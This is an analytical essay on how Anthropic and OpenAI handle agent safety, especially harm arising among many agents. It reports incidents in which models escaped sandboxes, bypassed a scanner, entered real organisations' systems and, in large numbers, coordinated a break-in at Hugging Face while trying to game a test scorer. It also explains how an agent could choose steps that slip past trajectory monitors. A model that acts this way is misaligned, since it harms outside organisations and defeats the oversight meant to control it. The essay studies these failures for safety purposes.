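- Each instance causes a small harm that it dismisses as negligible, and the harms add up.
- An instance notices a critical problem and reports it to another, which reports it to a third, and so on, but the report never reaches anyone who can fix it.
- Several instances notice a critical problem, but none responds because it is unclear whose job it is.
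- Some instances have information that would solve a problem, but they don't share it because nobody has told them about the problem.

The third failure can make a larger group less safe than a single agent. Suppose an agent alone would report a fault 90% of the time, but in a group of five, each agent expects another to deal with it and so reports it only 30% of the time. If the agents decide independently, the probability that all five fail to report it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, compared with 10% for the lone agent. Five copies of one model may well not decide independently, and if they always made the same choice, the fault would go unreported 70% of the time.

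Anthropic lists learned governance under "Miscellaneous", a heading it uses for two areas that it considers promising but that don't fit cleanly elsewhere. The placement shows that none of the six main categories had an obvious place for failures among aligned agents. Anthropic says that it does research in some of the areas in the post but lacks the capacity to invest in many others. It doesn't specify which applies to learned governance.

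### What learned governance would require

Anthropic uses "governance" to mean restrictions on what agents may do in a given context, or incentives for behaviour that helps others. Human organisations use both to deal with similar failures. Anthropic suggests it may be possible to learn such rules from observation, so that they adapt as new problems appear. It recommends both game theory and experiments, but doesn't describe a method.

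Any method would need records of what the agents did, a measure of how the whole group fared, and someone with the authority to change the rules. In the ten-firm case, the operator of the shared service could find a suitable fee for bulk requests by trial and error. At a fee of 2, a request still gains the sender's firm 2, so all ten agents send one and the group loses 50, not counting the fees. At a fee of 5, no agent sends a request and the loss disappears. The operator can discover this without knowing what a request is worth to each firm. Under the tax that Tomašev and colleagues propose, someone would first have to estimate the harm.

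An operator that measures only the load on the service might set the fee too high. Suppose one firm occasionally has a request that is worth 20 to it instead of 5. The request still costs the ten firms 10 in total, so the group is 10 better off if the agent sends it. A fee of 9, which equals the harm to the other nine firms, would let this request through, because its sender would still gain 20 − 1 − 9 = 10. But an operator looking only at load would find that higher fees never increased it. The operator might then settle on a fee of 25, which would block the useful request along with the harmful ones.

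Incentives could go wrong in a similar way. A reward might get the five silent agents to report problems, but it could also produce thousands of trivial reports that make the important one hard to find. The rules would have to keep changing as the agents adapted to them.

Rare disasters are even harder to learn from. Operators can study many low-stakes examples of a slow database, but they can't let their agents cause catastrophes until a pattern emerges. Simulations could supply some examples if agents behave in them as they would in the real world.

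Learned governance would be easiest to try inside one large organisation, which can collect the records and impose rules on all its agents.

### Agents as products

Anthropic's guidance for the agents it sells starts with the case of one person using one agent. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) sets out five principles: keep people in control, make the agent's behaviour transparent, align it with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure the agent's interactions. For instance, an agent that finds a company overspending on software should get approval before it cancels any subscriptions. Claude Code, a programming agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, can only read files by default and must ask before it changes anything.

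The framework discusses other agents as a security problem. An attacker might exploit weaknesses in an agent's tools or in its subagents, which are agents it gives part of its work to. Security measures against such attacks don't address a group of honest agents that pass a problem to one another without solving it.

In an April 2026 follow-up, Anthropic pays more attention to the system around the model. It divides an agent into the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and the environment it runs in. It notes that most policy discussion centres on the model, although a well-trained model can still do harm if a tool is too permissive or its environment is exposed. This approach covers the whole of one deployed agent, a broader scope than that of most of the 2025 research directions.

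The follow-up also covers groups of agents. Agents in products such as Claude Code increasingly hand work to subagents, other instances of Claude working in parallel, so users no longer have a single sequence of actions to follow. Anthropic says it is exploring ways to coordinate subagents and will use what it learns to design oversight for them. This research could help with problems that circulate without reaching a person. But it aims to help users understand and steer the subagents' work, and Anthropic doesn't mention learning rules from the group's behaviour.

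Anthropic trains Claude to pause and ask when a task is ambiguous. In its usage data, Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A subagent may be able to ask only another instance of Claude, which may have no more information about what the user wants.

### Company policy on catastrophic risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first RSP in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Gaps in Anthropic's policy may therefore matter outside the company too.

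Version 3.0 has four thresholds that call for stronger protections:

- AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- AI can significantly help better-resourced groups to cause far worse damage with such weapons than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.
- AI has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
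- AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of leading research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

None of these is a threshold for interaction between agents. The sabotage threshold comes closest, since it covers AI that a company uses widely in its own work. Anthropic recommends that developers show such AI is safe by combining restrictions and monitoring with evidence that their models either can't commit sabotage unnoticed or have no tendency to deceive. That evidence would be little help in judging the risk from thousands of honest agents that each ignored a small harm.

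The policy does address a similar problem among AI developers. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from recommendations that it will follow only under certain conditions. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. A careful developer would be much like the one firm in ten whose agent holds back. Anthropic thus bases its policy on the idea that sensible decisions by separate companies can add up to a bad result, but it doesn't apply the idea to agents.

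GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to leave commitments in place that a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

Version 3.0 also requires Risk Reports every three to six months, in which Anthropic must consider together its models' capabilities, the threats they pose and the protections around them. The reports cover all its released models, and internal models that pose significant additional risks. The four thresholds are a minimum, so Anthropic could add a threat from interaction without rewriting the policy.

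The first report, from February 2026, includes about a page by Anthropic under the heading "Limited opportunity for collusion". Collusion is a form of interaction, but it requires agents to work together against their overseers, whereas the four failures in the 2025 recommendations require no bad intent. Anthropic also tested how Claude Opus 4.6 behaves toward others, which measures the disposition of a single model. When told to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants.

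Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. In its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3, Anthropic mainly describes changes to the thresholds for weapons and AI research and to the outside review of Risk Reports, and mentions no change concerning interaction. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has the same main sections as version 3.0.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. His praise assumes that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst of it.

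### The evaluation incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment run by an outside evaluator, with their usual cyber safeguards deliberately switched off. A configuration error had left the environment open to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that case, the testers had intentionally given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

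The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's account largely supports this criticism. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation, and that it had generally run automated reviews only after the tests, on a sample of evaluation transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A review of one transcript in 100, chosen at random, has about a 3% chance of including at least one of three bad runs.

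Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness. The models' instructions described their surroundings as simulated, and the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet to fit that belief. They were also reckless in their willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The tests may have added to the confusion, because Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

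The model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain its behaviour. In a later assessment, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

Anthropic also reports that the models kept to their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. It says each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. The incidents are therefore evidence about the model and the one deployed agent, whereas OpenAI's incident of the same month involved a large group of agents.

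#### Changes to testing and training

Anthropic's changes mostly concern single agents too. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models while it put new protections in place. It now runs a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must commit to checking before every test that the environment is closed, instructing the model about what is off limits, and monitoring its reasoning and actions in real time. They should also confirm that the task is possible, because an agent given an impossible task will often look for a way around it.

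Anthropic looks for part of the cause in training, where a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and its checks flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks.

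To study the effect of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. It then tested the model in scenarios where another AI simulated the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several publicly available Claude models.

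The experiment is good evidence that concentrated reward hacking can make a model reckless. It is weaker evidence that reward hacking explains the incidents, because Anthropic's ordinary training has far fewer flaws that allow it, and the company treats the connection as a hypothesis. Anthropic's released models did well in simulation, but this is only partly reassuring because some Claude models had already entered real systems during tests.

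One failure in the training checks resembles the failures of groups that the Alignment Science team had described. Automated monitors flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so training continued and a critical problem was reported but not fixed. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, a small governance change that people made after learning from the failure.

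### Anthropic's own agents

In September 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents on the same platform may share computers, code or services, and so affect one another. If each of the 30,000 made a request that tied up a shared database for a tenth of a second, the database would be busy for 50 minutes, even though each agent could reasonably treat its own request as negligible.

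Anthropic says that by early April its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional methods of controlling access and monitoring activity. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. After the summer's incidents, it extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It also runs automated reviews of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, which could prevent some harm to systems that many agents share. But these system-level safeguards are mainly meant to stop intruders and misbehaving agents, and weren't designed to measure the combined effects of many acceptable actions.

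None of the goals in the 19 October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap concerns harm from interaction between agents. The RSP requires the company to publish this roadmap, and Anthropic treats its goals as public targets but not firm commitments. In the October version, it added a policy proposal on embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, due in December, and one on the pace of AI development, due in January 2027. It also retired its alignment goal in its existing form while it considers which goals would be most effective.

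Two of the goals could still provide useful tools. Anthropic wants to investigate some cyberattacks automatically by 1 January 2027 by looking for patterns across many users, much as Bowman suggested in 2024. It also wants to be moving toward "eyes on everything" by that date, which would mean keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. These records would provide much of the evidence needed for learned governance. Anthropic already has authority over its own agents, so it would mainly have to add a measure of how the whole group performs.

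## OpenAI's move from single answers to long-running agents

In December 2023, before it had many agents, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues on who should be responsible for the harm an agent does. They noted that GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They also treated agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can pursue harder goals in more complex environments, adapt to surprises and work with less supervision.

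### Who answers for an agent

Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility among three parties. The model developer trains the network, the system deployer builds and runs the product around it, and the user gives the agent its goal. A company can have more than one of these roles or share a role with other companies.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have made the agent ask before it spent money, and the user could have refused to let it buy anything. The airline could also have required a person's consent. Since each party can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on baseline practices for each role, so that people can work out who fell short after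 an accident. They want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

They propose seven practices and are frank about the problems with each.

| Practice | What it involves | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability | The deployer or user tests the agent on the intended task | Rare errors add up over a long sequence of actions |
| Limiting actions and requiring approval | The deployer blocks some actions and makes the agent ask before others | People who must approve many actions stop thinking about each one |
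| Setting default behaviour | The developer trains the agent to avoid disruption and to ask when unsure | Frequent questions annoy users and may touch on private matters |
| Making activity legible | The deployer shows the user the agent's actions and reasoning | The written reasoning may not be what the model relied on |
| Automatic monitoring | A second AI system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions | An input that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too |
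| Attributability | An identifier links the agent to an accountable person | Criminals have good reason to forge identifiers |
| Interruptibility | The user can always shut down the agent and any agents it has started | An agent that stops halfway can leave a mess |

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time.

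Shavit and colleagues also foresaw that an agent might get around a ban on an action by persuading a person to take it. They doubted that the sandboxes of the time could contain highly capable agents, and said the seven practices were not enough even for systems that already existed.

Shavit and colleagues discuss interaction between agents mainly under "indirect impacts", after the practices. Agents trained on similar data may all fail at once, and may spread the failure by messaging one another or changing what the others read. For example, a lender whose chatbot normally gets 1% of its 10,000 daily applications wrong might employ enough staff to handle those 100 cases. A fault that affected every copy of the chatbot would send the staff all 10,000. Shavit and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole ecosystem of agents to catch such failures, but don't say who would do it.

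They also describe a competition problem. A software company might let agents write code without supervision because its rivals do, and every company could end up with insecure code even though each would have preferred to go more slowly.

The division of responsibility doesn't help much here, because developers, deployers and users could follow all seven practices and the ten firms that share a service would still lose 50. Shavit and colleagues accept that indirect effects will need measures beyond those they propose, so on OpenAI's 2023 agenda, harm between agents remained a problem for society in general.

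### Learning by release

OpenAI set out its wider approach in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it initially withheld its GPT-2 language model over fears of malicious use. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, a developer can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Chief executive Sam Altman traces the strategy to the GPT-2 episode, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*.

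OpenAI sorts the dangers into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Harm between aligned agents would have to go under societal disruption, but OpenAI describes that category in terms of inequality, social tension and changing values. It mentions "networks of interacting agents" only once, when it says it wants people to be able to intervene and switch them off through remote monitoring, containment and fail-safes. It doesn't discuss what the agents might do to one another while everything is working.

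The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's process for handling the most severe risks, didn't fill the gap. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three capabilities with established tests and safeguards: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy was only a research category, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. The criteria for a tracked risk also include being "instantaneous or irremediable", so the framework excludes harm that builds up slowly and that people can put right. Leaving such harm to iterative deployment is reasonable as long as somebody is looking for it.

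Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the 2025 document is mostly very good, and he currently supports iterative deployment. But in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he rejects three assumptions he finds in the document.

One assumption is that AI will remain a "mere tool". OpenAI may design its agents to keep people in the loop, but competitors and customers will remove the people as soon as they stop adding anything. With everyone following local incentives, people could gradually lose control without any misuse or misalignment. He would like OpenAI to highlight this as a fourth category of risk. It is much closer to the ten-firm problem than any of OpenAI's three existing categories.

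Another assumption, which he calls "economic normal", is that property, basic rights and access to essentials will survive the arrival of AGI largely intact. This matters less for agents. OpenAI itself expects the world to change more than it has since the 1500s.

The third is that progress will have no abrupt phase changes. Mowshowitz expects safety methods to stop working at some point, just as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. He also draws a different lesson from GPT-2 than OpenAI does. In his view, the fears turned out to be groundless, but nobody knew that beforehand, and a cautious release let the company find out while it could still withdraw the model.

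He also doubts that stacking safeguards helps as much as OpenAI hopes, because a model that can get past one layer could probably get past the others. He would count four further layers as at most one extra chance, except against misuse and strange but non-malicious failures.

### When each step looks acceptable

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it also misbehaved in ways that existing tests hadn't captured.

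In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit results to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

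In another case the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then got around the scanner. It stated both in its comments to the user and in its private reasoning that it was acting to get past the scanner.

The difference in persistence gives Mowshowitz some support. The old sandbox worked partly because models stopped at obstacles, and that protection disappeared with a single new model.

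The scanner case also shows the weakness of checking actions one at a time. Many controls on AI assistants block forbidden actions, ask a person about sensitive ones and let the rest through. The agent that buys supplies has to read suppliers' confidential bids and write to suppliers about prices. If it reads one supplier's bid and then suggests a figure just below it to a rival, the message looks like ordinary haggling to anyone who doesn't know what the agent has just read. Banning either kind of action would make the agent useless, and a person who approves each email would need to remember everything the agent had seen, perhaps over several days.

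OpenAI's answer is to judge the agent's whole sequence of actions, or trajectory, by the outcome it is working toward. Some arithmetic suggests why this could work. Suppose that one task in 1,000 involves an attempt to evade a safeguard, and that each step the agent takes in such a task is 1.2 times as likely to appear there as in honest work. One step raises the chance that the agent is evading a safeguard only from 0.1% to about 0.12%. After 40 steps, the combined ratio is 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, and the chance is about 60%.

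The calculation assumes that each step adds independent evidence. An agent with information about how the monitor worked could choose steps that are just as common in honest work, and the ratio would stay at 1 however long the monitor watched. The OpenAI model's comments described what it was doing, which gave a monitor that read them far better evidence than the actions alone would have. Trajectory monitoring therefore depends a good deal on models continuing to reason openly.

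### The pause, four changes and a replay

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before restoring it.

First, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, and it reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. That's encouraging, although tests built from past incidents are best at finding repeats of them.

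OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After it trained the new model to retain them, the model stayed aligned for longer. Some apparent disobedience may therefore be forgetting, but that can't explain the scanner case, in which the model deliberately evaded a restriction.

The third change was a monitor that checks the model's trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

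These last two changes rely heavily on the user. Shavit and colleagues had worried about people approving actions by reflex, and a user whose week-long job has stopped for the third time has a strong incentive to let it continue. The user is also a poor judge of harm to other people. In the ten-firm case, for example, the user gains 4 from the action that a monitor ought to question.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal settings in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It doesn't report how many settings it replayed, what share of the misaligned actions the old and new safeguards caught, or how often the new monitor stopped legitimate work. The replays also allow only a rough comparison with the original runs. OpenAI cautions that the model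 won't necessarily repeat the same misaligned action in a replay, partly because the company couldn't rebuild the settings perfectly.

The low-severity examples are not entirely reassuring either. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both attempts did little damage partly because they failed. Mowshowitz's later commentary, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if something prevents it, and OpenAI's list of misses would look worse by that standard.

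OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It had deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less.

### A result that reached another company's agent

OpenAI reports in a footnote that it quickly withdrew the speedrun submission, but that other participants had already seen it and six successive world-record entries cite it. According to the same footnote, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found the submission while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating it on the same contest. Claude used the discoveries in its own entry and credited the source.

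Claude did what a good researcher would do and nobody was harmed, but the contact was unplanned. A model that one company had told to keep its result private influenced a second company's model, which a third company was testing. The influence ran only one way, so this is at most a very simple multi-agent system.

A trajectory monitor at OpenAI could have stopped the upload, but it couldn't have tracked what Claude did with the result. A monitor on Claude would have recorded only that it read a public page and gave proper credit. Both records would have looked much the same if the published method had contained a subtle error. Claude's use of the result also affected Prime Intellect's evaluation, because its entry partly reflected the work of a competitor's model and so didn't measure only how well Claude does research by itself.

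### What iterative deployment needs

OpenAI presents the July case as support for iterative deployment, and it largely is. The company's tests missed these failures, and actual use exposed them. OpenAI then used iterative deployment partly to find out when to stop, as Mowshowitz had asked.

But the method depends on surviving the first failure. A developer that publishes a result by mistake can learn from it and do better with the next model. Mowshowitz points to deployments that a company can't undo, such as one where a model copies itself beyond its developer's reach, and anything the developer learned from that would come too late.

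OpenAI replies that early access was limited and monitored so that it could pause or roll back. This is a good reply for failures that stay on the company's own computers. It is less convincing for the upload, which happened during an internal evaluation and still reached the public, because closing a submission doesn't undo its disclosure to people who have already read it. OpenAI had limited who could use the model, but the sandbox failed to limit what the model could reach.

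Small trials can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has slightly less than a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000. If the company then expands to a million sessions, it should expect about 100 such failures. A larger trial would be more likely to reveal the problem but would also expose more people to it.

OpenAI doesn't claim that iterative deployment will always be safe. In 2025 it accepted that some future models might pose unacceptable risks, and said it might test these models in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only tools that the models had developed. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when developers must solve serious alignment problems before going further. Such periods are hard to recognise in advance. The main argument for iterative deployment is that tests before release miss important failures. If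 so, those tests are weak evidence that a model's first failure in use will be minor.

A limited release may even be misleading about harm between agents. If only one of the ten firms tries an agent that sends bulk requests, that firm gains 4 and reports a success. The other nine each lose 1, which they might easily blame on a slow day. With four such agents, the firms that own them still gain, and they start to lose money only when a sixth joins. A developer that expanded its release step by step and listened to its own customers would hear good news for most of the rollout.

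That harm is recoverable, so iterative deployment could still address it if OpenAI measured the load on the shared service as well as customer satisfaction.

### Monitoring more of what agents do

OpenAI extended its monitoring after agents in one of its evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the main training runs, and hadn't covered all training and other use of models with tools. The new system examines a model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

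OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it. Shavit and colleagues had feared that a monitor might double the cost. A rival that skipped monitoring would still save the 20%, which is the kind of competitive pressure they had warned about.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, from 29 October, describes the system in more detail. Classifiers that need little compute first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use in the cases the classifiers flag and in a random 5% of the rest. The main training runs and internal programming work go straight to this reviewer. If the reviewer finds something, an investigating agent can reconstruct events from transcripts across the agent's context windows (the stretches of text a model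 can read at one time).

This should help with the problem seen in the July model, whose misbehaviour could extend over more text than any reviewer reads at once. But the stages, as NDTV Profit describes them, track one agent over time, so they would probably miss harm that several agents cause together when each agent's transcript looks ordinary.

OpenAI also ran a second replay. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company fed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a cleaner test than July's because a recording doesn't change from one run to the next. But it covers only one incident, and OpenAI built the expanded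 system after studying that incident. Although many agents took part in the attack, a monitor can recognise a sandbox escape from a single agent's record.

A better sign is that in September the system caught a new problem, a training run that had reached the live internet. It flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Safety cases for training runs

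On 28 September OpenAI went further and proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any leading run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. The company calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

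The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises many of the technical safeguards. Under these, developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and use live monitoring that can pause a run.

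The guidelines' operational requirements, as Mowshowitz outlines them, include approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, along with a record of dissenting views. He would add the board and members of the technical staff. He calls the full version a good list to aim for, but doesn't think that following all of it would make a sufficient safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also distrusts arguments that rely on listing risks. That worry applies particularly to harm from interactions between agents, which a list covers only if somebody thinks to add it.

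Such a safety case covers a training run, which produces a model. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't extend to internal or external deployment, where agents would encounter other people's systems and agents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, is likewise about models, specifically those covered by the EU's AI Act. It includes loss of control among its risks (OpenAI, 2026), but not interaction between agents.

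In November OpenAI described its safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access, which partly answers the objection about reach. But once employees start using a model, it can have access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

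According to the November account, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape their boundaries or communicate with agents that should be out of their reach. OpenAI treats contact between agents here as a breach to prevent, so these tests don't cover agents that are supposed to work together or customers' agents that meet on the open internet.

Another new control could help with groups of agents, whatever the cause of the problem. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt a research workload's further outputs within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research task doesn't need its own way to shut down. That would make it easier to stop agents that continue delegated work after the agent that assigned it is no longer running, provided they all run on OpenAI's machines.

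The most recent proposal focuses on the model again. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Before its models crossed each set threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the criteria would mainly concern whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

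OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. They also wouldn't reflect how many copies of a model are running, since 1,000 copies have the same perplexity as one.

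## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of the agendas

The number of copies mattered a good deal in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two long accounts came out on 26 August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The METR report is by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

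METR counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber safeguards.

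### From a request for help to a break-in

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't yield the flag. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the other 700.

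The agents could install software through a shared internal service, and they learned to leave notes for one another there. Other agents had started doing this in May, during training, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of it late that month. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to agents using the service as a message board, but decided the test could continue. On 4 July heavy agent traffic took the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of the response to the outage hadn't understood the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

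Late on 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a new board and asked for help. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. The attack then accounted for most of the traffic on the board.

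The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories along with some internal data. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Over the following six days, agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to a computing cluster.

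When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the break-in (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

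### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. METR thinks most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Within hours (less than four, according to Greenblatt's 2026 summary), the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted its flag on 9 July and received full marks, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

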